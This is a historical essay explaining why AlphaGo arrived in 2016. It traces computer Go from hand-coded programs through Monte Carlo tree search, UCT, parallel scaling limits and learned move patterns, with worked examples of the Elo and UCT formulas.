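# Why AlphaGo arrived in 2016 rather than earlier

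## The question and what a Go program has to do

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) described the program in the journal Nature, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and noted that observers had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

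AlphaGo came late, given the age of its parts. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), dates from 2006. MCTS grows a tree of possible moves and judges positions by the average result of many simulated continuations. Researchers had been training neural networks on Go since at least 1994. Yet in 2013, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud) still described programs as far weaker than the best human players, although the gap had narrowed considerably. Something else was missing, and the possible explanations range from computer chips to money.

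### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point, one of the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains capture through liberties, the empty points directly connected by grid lines to a stone or a connected string of stones. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string removes the whole string. A string that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. The rules forbid such a move unless it captures something.

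The aim in Go is to surround territory. The game ends when both players pass, and each player scores one point for every vacant point inside their own territory and one for every stone they have captured. In the association's example, on a small practice board, Black surrounds 15 points and captures one stone, for a total of 16, and White wins by one with 17 points of territory. Black moves first, an advantage worth about 7 points, so in games between equals White receives compensation called komi, which tournaments often set at 7.5 points to avoid draws.

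The rules of Go are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 legal moves and 80 moves in chess. A game with *b* legal moves per turn and a length of *d* moves has roughly *b*^*d* possible sequences, which gives 35^80, or about 10^123, for chess and 250^150, or about 10^360, for Go.

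Irpan (2016) objected, in a blog post written two months after the Lee Sedol match, that popular accounts often confuse the size of a game with its difficulty by presenting such numbers as the reason computers took longer to master Go. The objection is a good one, because no computer could search the 10^123 sequences in chess either, yet IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program for either game has to leave almost everything out of its search, and the shortcuts that worked in chess did not work in Go.

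### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places up to nine stones on the board before White's first move. One rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, so a 1-dan amateur who receives two stones from a 3-dan amateur should win about half of their games. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which spans only two or three stones in total. Handicaps let researchers measure programs against professionals long before any program could beat one in an even game.

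The Elo system expresses strength as a number of points, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that the stronger one wins. For a difference of *D* points, that chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a difference of 230 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.575), or about 0.27, so P is 1/1.27, or 79%. Silver and colleagues give the same figure and equate it with roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. Their methods section has *e* in place of 10 in the formula, which would make P only 64%, but their results fit the version with 10 better. One version of AlphaGo, rated 250 points above another, won 77% of the games between them, while the formula with 10 predicts 81% and the formula with *e* predicts 65%.

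Each added rating point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. A lead of 230 points means odds of nearly 4 to 1, and a lead of 460 points means odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of winning. Converting points into stones is less exact. Stronger players turn a small lead on the board into a win more reliably, so a stone is worth more points at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

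### Choosing moves and judging positions

A program that looks ahead builds a tree of positions, in which each legal move leads to a new position and each reply leads to another. In principle, the program could follow every branch to the end of the game and then work backwards, picking the best move for itself on its own turns and assuming the opponent always makes the most damaging reply. This procedure, called minimax search, finds perfect play in any game small enough to search completely. Chess and Go are too large for that, so the program has to be good at choosing which moves to consider and at judging who is ahead before the game is over.

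Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A program that considered only ten plausible moves at each turn would have just 10,000 sequences to examine, though this works only if the right move is usually among the ten. The game is still undecided after four moves, and more than a hundred may remain, so the program also has to estimate the result. Programmers call the rule that produces this estimate an evaluation function.

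In chess, a simple evaluation function works fairly well. A player who has lost a queen for nothing is almost certainly losing, and a program can detect this by adding up the values of the pieces. Chess programmers started with this count and refined it with other features of the position.

No stone in Go is inherently worth more than another, and because the players take turns placing them, the two sides have nearly equal numbers on the board for much of the game. A stone's worth depends on its position relative to the others. The British Go Association gives an example of a black string that lives if Black plays first on a particular point and dies if White does. A program cannot determine which will happen by counting stones, yet the outcome decides who gets every point the string occupies. Counting territory in mid-game does not solve the problem either. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues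 (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, point out that a player with less territory often has the better strategic position in exchange, and that a stone from the opening can affect the result hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions they knew of judged positions at the level of a beginner.

MCTS removed the need for an evaluation function. Scoring a finished game is easy, so the program plays many fast simulated games, or rollouts, from a position to the end and averages the results. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level, but their evaluations depended on the quality of the rollouts, in which both sides play quickly and rather badly.

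AlphaGo kept the tree search and used two neural networks to reduce it. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog, describe a policy network, which narrows the search by giving each legal move a probability, and a value network, which shortens it by estimating the winner from the position alone. AlphaGo still used rollouts, and averaged their results with the value network's estimates. In the match against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but each evaluation took far more computation.

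### How a program learns from games

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output comes closer to what the programmers want. A deep network is one with many layers; AlphaGo's policy network had 13. It was also a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of the board, so it can recognize a pattern it learned in one corner anywhere else.

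In supervised learning, the training examples come with answers. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS and trained the policy network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen in each position. Reinforcement learning has no such answers, so the program learns from the results of whole games it plays. Training makes the moves from games it won more probable and the moves from games it lost less probable. When the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the program, the method is called self-play.

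Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs already used simple models fitted to expert games. These models typically learned a weight for each of many small patterns of stones and added the weights up. "Learned evaluation" here covers both these models and neural networks, because both learn from data how to judge moves or positions.

The networks are more accurate than simpler models but need much more computation. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a network performs an enormous number of them for every position. Graphics processors (GPUs), first designed for drawing images, suit this work because they do many multiplications at once. Silver and colleagues reported that a simple pattern model predicted 24% of expert moves and took 2 microseconds to choose one. A policy network predicted about 55% and took about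 3 milliseconds, some 1,500 times as long.

### What could have been missing

The simplest explanation for the date is hardware. If learned judgement of this quality takes 1,500 times as much computation per move, perhaps nobody could use it until GPUs had become fast and cheap enough. Silver and Hassabis lend this some support by reporting that the work took a huge amount of computing power and made extensive use of Google's cloud service.

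Another possible explanation is that the idea of combining learned evaluation with search came late, but the broad idea existed by 2007. Silver and colleagues cite work from that year that combined MCTS with a learned choice of moves, and other work that combined it with a learned value function. Those models were shallow, mostly weighted sums of simple features. The narrower idea that a deep network, though slow, would improve a search enough to justify its computing time could still have been new in 2014.

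Researchers may instead have lacked the know-how to train deep networks. Those in the 1990s had the basic designs, including convolutional ones, but the networks that they and their successors trained on Go reached only weak kyu level, and only on small boards. In 2012, deep networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images. If Go also required the techniques that made this possible, a team in 2005 with ample hardware and the right plan might still have failed.

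The final possible explanation is organisational investment. On this view, the necessary components had been available for some years before an organisation was willing to pay to combine them. The Nature paper has 20 authors, all at DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, whereas a single programmer, Rémi Coulom, wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs that AlphaGo played in testing.

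All four conditions may have been necessary, but that would not explain the date. The date depends on the binding constraint, which is the missing condition whose earlier arrival would have brought the result forward. Testing a candidate requires establishing when the condition was first met and what would have happened if it had been met sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate hardware existed from 2010 but the necessary know-how only from 2013. Faster chips in 2005 would not have brought the result forward, while the same know-how in 2011 might have produced a professional-level program two years earlier.

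In practice, the conditions influence one another. Cheap GPUs let more researchers train networks, which spreads the know-how. A rich company can buy computing power several years before a university can afford it, so the date when hardware became sufficient depends on the budget. Progress on one condition can also make up for a shortage of another. For example, better training can produce a network that needs less search.

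A Go program also needs enough hardware for both training and play. Training compute is the computation developers use to make the program, and playing compute is what the program uses to choose its moves. AlphaGo's main training runs took about four weeks in total on 50 GPUs. For play, the single-machine version used 8 GPUs, and the distributed version that played Fan Hui used 176. A team with slower chips can train for months instead of weeks, but it can't extend the time allowed in a match. In the formal games against Fan Hui, each side had one hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. If the chips run the networks ten times more slowly, the program can evaluate only about a tenth as many positions before it has to move.

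## 1993 to 2006: the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search

### Hand-written programs

The strongest Go programs of the 1990s consisted largely of hand-coded knowledge. One was David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, the North American computer champion in 1993. According to *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993), its methods included pattern matching, tactical analysis and influence potentials. A library of patterns suggested moves for familiar local shapes. Tactical analysis used small searches to check, for example, whether a string of stones could escape capture. An influence potential gave each point a number that added up the effect of the stones around it. GNU Go, a free program from the Free Software Foundation, also relied on hand-coded patterns and local searches.

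Programs of this kind split the board into separate fights and analysed each one. That made the work manageable, but fights in Go affect one another, and a new rule could interfere with older ones. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) surveyed the field and linked it to machine learning, cognitive science and mathematical morphology, a technique from image analysis. Hand-written programs remained very hard to improve. One version of Many Faces was rated 16 kyu, and the latest version in 1993 had earned 12 kyu in hundreds of games against people on the Internet. Thirteen years later, Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *MoGo*, put the strongest programs at about 10 kyu and noted that good amateurs could beat them after giving nine handicap stones. The two rating scales may differ, but this is very little progress for a period in which computers became more than a hundred times faster.

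Chess programs had made far better use of faster computers. Their standard method, alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as minimax but skips branches that cannot change it. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a lead of 5 points and is examining a second move. Once it finds a reply that holds the lead to 3, it can drop the second move, because the opponent will choose that reply or a better one. With *b* legal moves per turn and a depth of *d* moves, a program that tries good moves first examines about *b*^(*d*/2) final positions instead of *b*^*d*, so it can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

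Alpha-beta search does not improve the estimates at the ends of the branches. Chess programs therefore stop searching only at quiet positions, where no capture is pending and a count of the pieces is fairly reliable. Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available. Chess methods failed to beat experienced Go players even on the small 9×9 board, where Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many legal moves per turn. The size of the game cannot explain that failure, so the lack of a good evaluation function probably does.

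### Random games as a judge of positions

*A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (Abramson and Korf, 1987) proposed a way to evaluate positions using only the rules of the game. It defined a position's value as its expected outcome, the average result if both sides play at random from there to the end. Exact values led to good decisions in games small enough to search completely, and estimates from a sample of random endings gave reasonable play in larger games. *Expected-outcome* (Abramson, 1990) showed that a simple program of this type could beat a standard evaluation function at Othello.

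Random games carry some information about a Go position, even though nobody plays that way. A nearly safe string will survive most of them, unlike a nearly dead one, so the average score reflects the difference without any rule about safety.

Brügmann, a physicist in Munich, wrote Gobble, the first Go program to work this way. It contained the rules and the principle that players should not fill in their own eyes. Without it, no string would ever be permanently safe and the random games would not end properly. Gobble gave each point the average score of all the random games in which a player was the first to move there, whether on move 5 or move 50. Each game therefore supplied information about almost every point. The first games were nearly random, and later ones increasingly favoured the moves with the best averages. Brügmann took this idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method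 that imitates the slow cooling of metal.

After playing 10,000 random games from an empty 9×9 board, Gobble valued moves near the centre at about 5 points and moves in the corners at about 1 or 2. Nobody had programmed this preference for the centre, which is sound on such a small board. Brügmann estimated Gobble's strength at 25 kyu, better than a human novice, but the basic version needed three handicap stones to have a chance against the Go program Many Faces.

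The averages were very noisy. Their error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so if individual scores vary by 100 points, measuring a move to within 1 point takes about 10,000 games. Brügmann could run only a few hundred per move. He also described storing the average value of each move as an answer to a particular earlier move, then as an answer to two earlier moves, and so on. With enough games, this would become a full tree search, but each average would rest on fewer games, and he postponed the idea.

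Ten years later, Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter took up random games again with two programs, Olga and Oleg. *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (2004) reported that simulated annealing had contributed little. Oleg with annealing beat Oleg without it by an average of 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. On the 9×9 board, the two programs were about as strong as Indigo, Bouzy's hand-written program, but they lost to GNU Go by more than 30 points a game. On the full board, Oleg needed about three hours per game and lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points.

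Both programs tended to choose moves that worked only if the opponent failed to answer. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried to fix this by searching two moves deep and applying minimax to the averages. Olga then took about two hours per game, and the results got slightly worse. They attributed this to statistical error in the averages. Suppose eleven moves all have a true value of 0, and the program measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the eleven measurements will average about 1.6. A program that takes the maximum therefore picks the move with the largest positive error and overrates the position. When it takes the minimum over the opponent's replies, it underrates the position for the same reason.

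### Crazy Stone and the slot-machine rule

If a program divides a limited number of rollouts equally among the moves, most of the rollouts go to bad moves. Bouzy addressed this by discarding a move once its average fell clearly behind. Coulom considered this dangerous in a tree, because averages change as the search deepens. A move may look poor until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it, and a program that has discarded the move will never find that follow-up.

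Coulom's program Crazy Stone gave every move some chance of receiving the next rollout, with a higher chance for moves it estimated were more likely to be better than the current best move. It stored its tree between rollouts, so each result improved the choice of the next rollout.

Crazy Stone also had to value a position from the values of the available moves. Coulom tested several formulas on 1,500 positions, comparing the value after a given number of simulations with a more reliable value after twice as many. With 128 simulations, the value of the best-looking move was too high by 37 points on average, the same effect that had spoiled Olga's two-move search. The plain average of all the simulations was too low by 3 points. With 262,144 simulations, both were within a point of the correct value, and the best move's value was more accurate than the average. Crazy Stone therefore started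 from the average and moved towards the best move's value as simulations accumulated.

In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, found a simpler solution in the theory of gambling. A player faces a row of slot machines whose payout rates are unknown. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one, while trying all of them equally wastes money. UCB1, a rule from 2002, adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, with a larger bonus for machines played less often, and picks the machine with the highest total. Their paper *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* treated every position in a search tree as a separate row of machines, with one machine for each legal move, and named the method UCT, for "UCB applied to trees".

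### The search step by step

MCTS repeats four steps until time runs out. In the form that the Go program MoGo used in 2006, they are as follows.

1. Selection: the program starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards, choosing at each position the move with the highest UCT score, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
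3. Rollout: it plays a fast simulated game from there to the end and scores it as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It does not store the positions in this part of the game.
4. Backup: it returns along the path through the tree, adding one visit to every position and recording the result from the point of view of the player who chose the move.

When time is up, the program can play the move with the best average result. Kocsis and Szepesvári used that choice.

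The UCT score of move *i* is

score = *w*/*n* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *w* is the number of wins after the move, *n* the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term is the move's win rate so far. The second is the bonus, which shrinks when the search tries the move and grows slowly when it tries the others. A move with no tries goes first.

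In an example position with three legal moves, the program has run 100 rollouts, 60 of them for move A. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the bonus for move A is √(2 × 4.605/60), or 0.39.

| Move | Wins | Tries | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The next rollout goes to C, the move with the worst record, because ten rollouts are too few to rule it out. If C loses four times in a row, its score drops to 1.03 while B's rises to 1.06, and B gets the next rollout. A bad move therefore still gets rollouts, but less and less often.

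The position as a whole has 54 wins in 100 rollouts, a value of 0.54. If A really is the best move and keeps winning 60% of the time, it will receive a growing share of the rollouts, and the position's value will climb towards 0.60. The average therefore approaches the minimax value without the program having to take the maximum of a few noisy estimates.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of rollouts grows. They had not yet built a program for a real game, but they tested UCT on artificial game trees. There it found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search. Plain Monte Carlo search, which divides rollouts equally among the moves, levelled off at a substantial error rate however long it ran.

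### What the new search achieved

Coulom entered Crazy Stone in a small-board tournament on the KGS server and won, though he attributed much of that to luck over six rounds. In longer tests it beat Indigo in 61% of games. Against GNU Go, which used only about 22 seconds per game, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. It lost mostly because of long tactical sequences, which GNU Go handled easily, and won by evaluating the whole board better, a weakness of hand-written programs. Later in 2006, Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the Computer Olympiad, an annual contest between programs.

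MoGo, developed by French researchers, was the first Go program to use UCT. When it entered its first tournaments in July 2006, it had a rating of about 1650 Elo on a server where programs played each other on 9×9 boards. By early August it was the top-ranked program there, at 1920, and by November it had reached 2200. By the Elo formula, the November version should have beaten the July version in about 96% of games.

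Much of this improvement came from better rollouts. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* describes how MoGo first checked whether the last move threatened a capture, then looked for familiar 3×3 patterns on the eight points around that move, and played a random move only if it found nothing else. These hand-written patterns improved MoGo more than a twelvefold increase in thinking time did. With 70,000 simulations per move, MoGo won 41% of its games against GNU Go when its rollouts were almost purely random and 80% when they used the patterns, a gain of about 300 Elo points. Giving the version with random rollouts 60 seconds per move instead of 5 raised its win rate from 26% to 52%, a gain of about 190 points.

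Researchers next applied Monte Carlo tree search to the full board, although Coulom had written that searching it with a single tree did not seem reasonable. MoGo finished second in a full-board tournament on KGS in December 2006, and Game AI Forum lists it as the gold medallist at the 2007 Olympiad. Crazy Stone matched the strongest hand-written programs on the full board after Coulom gave it patterns learned from expert games. Gelly and Silver's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* reports that MoGo was the first program to reach dan level on the 9×9 board. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues record that MoGo beat the professional Guo Juan in 2007, in a 9×9 game with ten minutes per side. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the 9×9 board.

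### Hardware or the missing rule

Go programs first used random games in 1993, thirteen years before MCTS appeared. The timings reported in the papers show how much of the delay was due to slow computers. Brügmann wrote that several hundred games took about a minute on a PC with a 286 processor and a few seconds on an IBM workstation. The table uses 500 games for "several hundred" and four seconds for "a few seconds".

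| Program and computer | Random 9×9 games per second | Games in a 30-second move |
|---|---|---|
| Gobble, 286 PC, 1993 | 8 | 250 |
| Gobble, IBM workstation, 1993 | 125 | 3,750 |
| Oleg, 2 GHz computer, 2003 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Crazy Stone, Athlon 3400+ PC, 2006 | 17,000 | 510,000 |

Between 1993 and 2006 the number of rollouts per move rose by a factor of about 2,000 on a PC and about 140 on a workstation. Some of that increase came from better code. Bouzy and Helmstetter thought a first round of optimisation could make a program ten times faster. A 1993 PC could play only about three random games for each opening move on a 9×9 board, far too few for a tree search.

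Monte Carlo Go programs improved greatly between 2003 and 2006, and hardware can account for very little of the gain. Olga ran 7,000 rollouts per second for about ten minutes per game, or roughly 4.2 million in all. Crazy Stone ran 17,000 per second for four minutes, or about 4.1 million. Olga lost to GNU Go by 34 points on average, while Crazy Stone won a quarter of its games against a later version of GNU Go. Game scores in Bouzy and Helmstetter's experiments typically varied by about 15 points, so Olga's average loss would correspond to winning perhaps one or two games in a hundred. The comparison is imperfect because Crazy Stone's rollouts took more account of captures.

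An experiment with MoGo more directly isolates the effect of how rollouts are divided among moves. Wang and Gelly used a variant of UCB1 with a smaller bonus, which they multiplied by different constants while keeping the rollouts almost random. With the normal bonus, MoGo won 39% of its games against GNU Go. With a twentieth of that bonus, it concentrated on whichever move did well early and won 3%. With six times the normal bonus, it spread its rollouts too evenly and won 20%. Dividing the rollouts poorly could therefore weaken the program more than a twelvefold cut in thinking time.

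By a rough estimate from these timings, hardware was probably the main obstacle to MCTS for most of the 1990s, and the missing rule was the main obstacle from about 2000 to 2006. Random-game speed rose 80-fold between the 1993 workstation and the 2003 computer, or doubled about every 19 months. Using random rollouts and 5 seconds per move, MoGo won 26% of its games against GNU Go in 2006. If its computer was about as fast as Coulom's, one a sixth as fast could have done the same with 30 seconds per move. At the 19-month doubling rate, such computers existed by about 2000.

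The mathematics does not seem to have been the difficulty. Statisticians had published the essential theory of the slot-machine problem by 1985, and Coulom's rule, which differed from UCB1, also worked. By 2005 other researchers had used confidence bonuses to guide simulations in planning problems, but their method discarded the results after each visit instead of keeping them in a tree. Few people were in a position to bring these ideas to Go. When Bouzy and Helmstetter reviewed earlier work on random simulations in games without chance or hidden information, they discussed only Abramson and Brügmann. Coulom credited Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot with introducing him to the subject.

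Slow computers may help to explain why so few people had tried. A researcher in 1993 who had thought of UCT could have demonstrated it on a workstation by allowing eleven minutes per move, but would have struggled to improve it. Gelly and colleagues estimated that testing one change to MoGo over 800 games took 80 hours, which they considered too slow for automatic tuning. The same test would have taken more than a year on the 1993 workstation.

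## 2006 to 2014: more processors and slowing progress

An MCTS program can use any extra computing power to run more rollouts, so Go programmers could now try to make their programs stronger by adding processors, as chess programmers had done for decades. In 2008 MoGo ran on Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer, and beat Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, in a handicap game on the full board. Müller (2015) gives the handicap as eight stones, though other accounts often say nine. With either handicap, the win was a clear advance on the hand-written programs. Couëtoux and colleagues note that by 2000 no program had won with nine stones even against the strong young players who played the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual computer tournament.

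If hardware had been the limiting factor, larger machines should have closed the rest of the gap. Several programmers measured how much stronger extra computing power made Go programs.

### What a doubling of computing power bought

Rollouts are easy to run in parallel, but MCTS uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide where the next one should start. If 64 processors search the same tree at once, they all follow the highest scores to the same position and do nearly the same work. Programmers reduced this problem with virtual loss, in which each processor temporarily records a loss for the moves it is following. This lowers those moves' scores and steers other processors toward different moves. When the rollout ends, its real result replaces the temporary loss.

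Separate machines in a cluster cannot share one search tree quickly enough, so each of MoGo's machines grew its own tree and exchanged statistics on the most visited positions about three times a second. As a result, the machines duplicated much of one another's work. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the Japanese program Zen, running on a single four-core machine, beat both MoGo on 640 cores and Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, on 80 cores.

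Richard Segal, who ran Fuego on IBM's computers, measured the limits of the search itself separately from the losses caused by sharing it among processors. He first had Fuego play 1,000 full-board games against itself on a single core, with one side given twice as much time as the other. He then repeated the experiment with longer and longer times. Each doubling added fewer Elo points than the one before, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off far below perfect play.

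Segal then simulated an ideal machine on which threads could share the tree with no overhead. With virtual loss, the search used at least 64 parallel threads almost perfectly, compared with only eight without it. Thousands of threads would still have helped little at tournament speeds, because they would have brought Fuego close to its maximum strength.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces two experiments with similar results, one on the open-source program Pachi and the other on MoGo and a weaker program called FatMan. In the middle of the range, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, enough for a program to win roughly 65% of its games against a copy with half the computation, but later doublings added less.

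If each doubling adds less strength than the last, the total gain from all future doublings can be limited. For example, if the next doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds 20% less than the one before, all future doublings together add 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 points. Segal estimated that Fuego, running on IBM's 32-core competition machine, was already within 500 points of the best it could ever do.

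That would not have been enough to match a professional. In *Go questions*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, Coulom put the programs' usual handicap against professionals at about five stones, or more than 1,000 Elo points. Segal guessed that Fuego on its competition machine was 200 to 300 points weaker than Zen and Erica, two of the best programs. If these estimates are right, Fuego with unlimited hardware would have been 200 to 300 points stronger than the best programs of the day, but still at least 700 points weaker than a professional.

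Don Dailey, who had published the experiment on MoGo and FatMan, did not believe in such a ceiling. He argued that the evidence was anecdotal unless somebody had played a few thousand games at a day per move. Segal expected any well-written MCTS program to reach perfect play eventually, as the theory of UCT suggests. He also accepted that a fitted curve may not distinguish a ceiling from extremely slow improvement. A move may look good for a million rollouts before the search finds the reply that refutes it, and the search may then have to visit that reply millions of times before the move's average falls far enough for the program to prefer another. Improvement this slow does not help a program that has to move within a minute or two.

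Segal suspected that Fuego reached its ceiling so early because of its design, and that a program that got more out of each position in its tree would level off higher. Fuego's losses to strong players give a good idea of what was wrong.

### Fights that rollouts get wrong

*Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* (Müller, 2010) analyses a 13×13 game between Fuego and Shang-Rong Tsai, a 6-dan amateur. Fuego ran on an IBM machine with 56 cores and played Black with two handicap stones. After White's move 117, White had 26.5 points and Black about 18, so Black's position was lost. But after more than 3 million rollouts, Fuego's search gave Black a 60% chance of winning.

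To find out why, Müller recorded who owned each point at the end of the rollouts, on a scale from −1 (always White) to +1 (always Black). In the top left, White had won a capturing race, a fight in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. The correct value there was −1, but the rollouts gave about −0.2. In the bottom left, some white stones were completely safe, but the rollouts gave +0.25, which means that Black captured them in more than 60% of the simulated games.

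Müller then repeated the search with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million rollouts. The values in the top left improved, but those in the bottom left did not.

One sample rollout shows how the error arises. A few random moves nearby put White's safe stones in danger, and White had to defend at one of two points. The rollout rules covered captures, escapes from capture and a set of familiar local patterns. None of these rules led to either point, so Fuego could have found the defence only by picking it at random. Elsewhere White filled in some of its own eye space and lost a whole group. Later fights came out correctly, but Black won the simulated game because of these two reversals.

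More rollouts reduce random error but not this kind of error. With 10 million rollouts, the random error in a win rate of 60% is less than 0.02 percentage points. Fuego had precisely measured how often Black wins when two weak players finish the game, which is different from Black's chance against Tsai.

In principle the tree corrects the rollouts, because it eventually grows through the whole fight and finds the right replies. This works reasonably well when there is only one fight on the board. If there are three, each with 100 variations worth checking, a human player can read them one at a time and examine 300 variations in all. A single tree that mixes moves from all three may have to search up to a million (100³) combinations, and has to solve each fight again under each variation of the others. Müller (2011), in *Challenges in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, reported that Fuego's evaluations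 were about 20 points off in the game against Tsai and in another 13×13 game. He called both the rollouts and the single global search "fundamentally flawed".

In May 2012 Aja Huang, who later became the second author of the AlphaGo paper, announced a set of 35 test positions on the 9×9 board that he and Müller had designed for a study of these limits, which appeared in 2013. In 15 of the positions, one side had two safe groups and needed both of them to live. If rollouts wrongly kill each group a quarter of the time, at least one dies in 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of the rollouts, and the program thinks it is still in the game. (One of the 15 was later found to be faulty, since one group could be killed.)

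The other 20 positions involved seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever side fills one loses its stones. Good players leave a seki alone, and both groups live. Near the end of a rollout, the shared liberties are among the last empty points, so one side often plays there and loses its group.

Fuego, Pachi, The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go all failed many of the tests. Coulom (2012) reported a better result for Crazy Stone. His first run used the wrong komi, but after he corrected it, the program made only three apparent errors on the seki positions when it had plenty of time. The failures were therefore not inevitable in MCTS programs.

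The usual remedy was to put more Go knowledge into the rollouts, as Zen's programmers did. This brought back some of the difficulties of hand-written programs, and Müller asked in his 2011 talk whether it meant going "back to the bad old days". He had already written a fix that greatly improved Fuego's handling of seki, but he left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall.

### Learned patterns in the search

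Programs could also learn Go knowledge from data, and researchers combined learned evaluation with MCTS almost as soon as MCTS was invented. In 2006 David Stern and colleagues at Microsoft Research extracted patterns of stones from a large collection of expert games and estimated how strongly each pattern predicted a move. The resulting model, which was not a complete Go program, ranked the expert's move first about a third of the time.

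Coulom's method, published in 2007, achieved similar accuracy and went into Crazy Stone. It treats a choice between moves as a contest between players with different ratings. Each feature of a move, such as a local pattern or an escape from capture, has a learned strength, and the strength of the move is the product of the strengths of its features. The probability that an expert plays move *i* is

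P(*i*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ),

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of move *i* and *m* is the number of legal moves. Three moves with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With only two moves, this is the Elo formula in another form.

Crazy Stone used these probabilities to choose moves in its rollouts and to limit the tree. At a new position it searched only the most probable moves and added others as the number of rollouts grew. AlphaGo's policy network later did the same basic job.

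In the same year, Gelly and Silver added a learned value function to UCT in MoGo. The function came from RLGO, a program that estimated the winner from patterns of up to 3×3 points. RLGO had learned the patterns' weights by playing 9×9 games.

A program can use such an estimate by giving each new move some imaginary results. If the function estimates that a move wins 60% of the time, the program might start the move with 30 wins in 50 tries. After 50 real rollouts, the estimate makes up half of the average. After 5,000 it makes up only 1%, so a wrong estimate does little lasting harm. The learned function improved MoGo when used in this way. When it chose the moves in the rollouts instead, MoGo did worse than with its hand-written patterns, even though RLGO alone played better than the patterns alone.

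A second extension, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), revived Brügmann's idea from 1993 of crediting a move with every simulated game in which a player makes it, early or late. The program relies on these rough values at first and gradually gives more weight to the move's own results. In one common version, that weight is

√(*n* / (*n* + 3*k*)),

where *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move and *k* is a constant the programmer chooses. If *k* is 1,000, the move's own results have a weight of 6% after 10 tries, 50% after 1,000 and 99% after 100,000. Gelly and Silver credited RAVE and the prior estimates with MoGo's rise to dan level on the 9×9 board.

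RAVE became standard in strong programs, but the value function learned by reinforcement did not. According to Couëtoux and colleagues, nobody reproduced the gains from it, and MoGo's programmers later removed it. Programs continued to use learned patterns to choose moves, and by 2013 every strong program used a pattern database of some kind.

These simple models had several limits. A pattern describes a small area around a move, but whether a group lives may depend on stones on the other side of the board. Larger patterns contain more information but occur less often, so there are fewer examples to learn from. Expert games also contain few bad moves, which makes it hard to learn what to avoid. The models also combined separate features by adding or multiplying, so they could not easily represent cases where one stone matters only if two others are present. Programmers still wrote rules by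 hand for capturing tactics, life and death, threats and moves that prepare a later attack, all of which Couëtoux and colleagues list among the things that patterns express badly.

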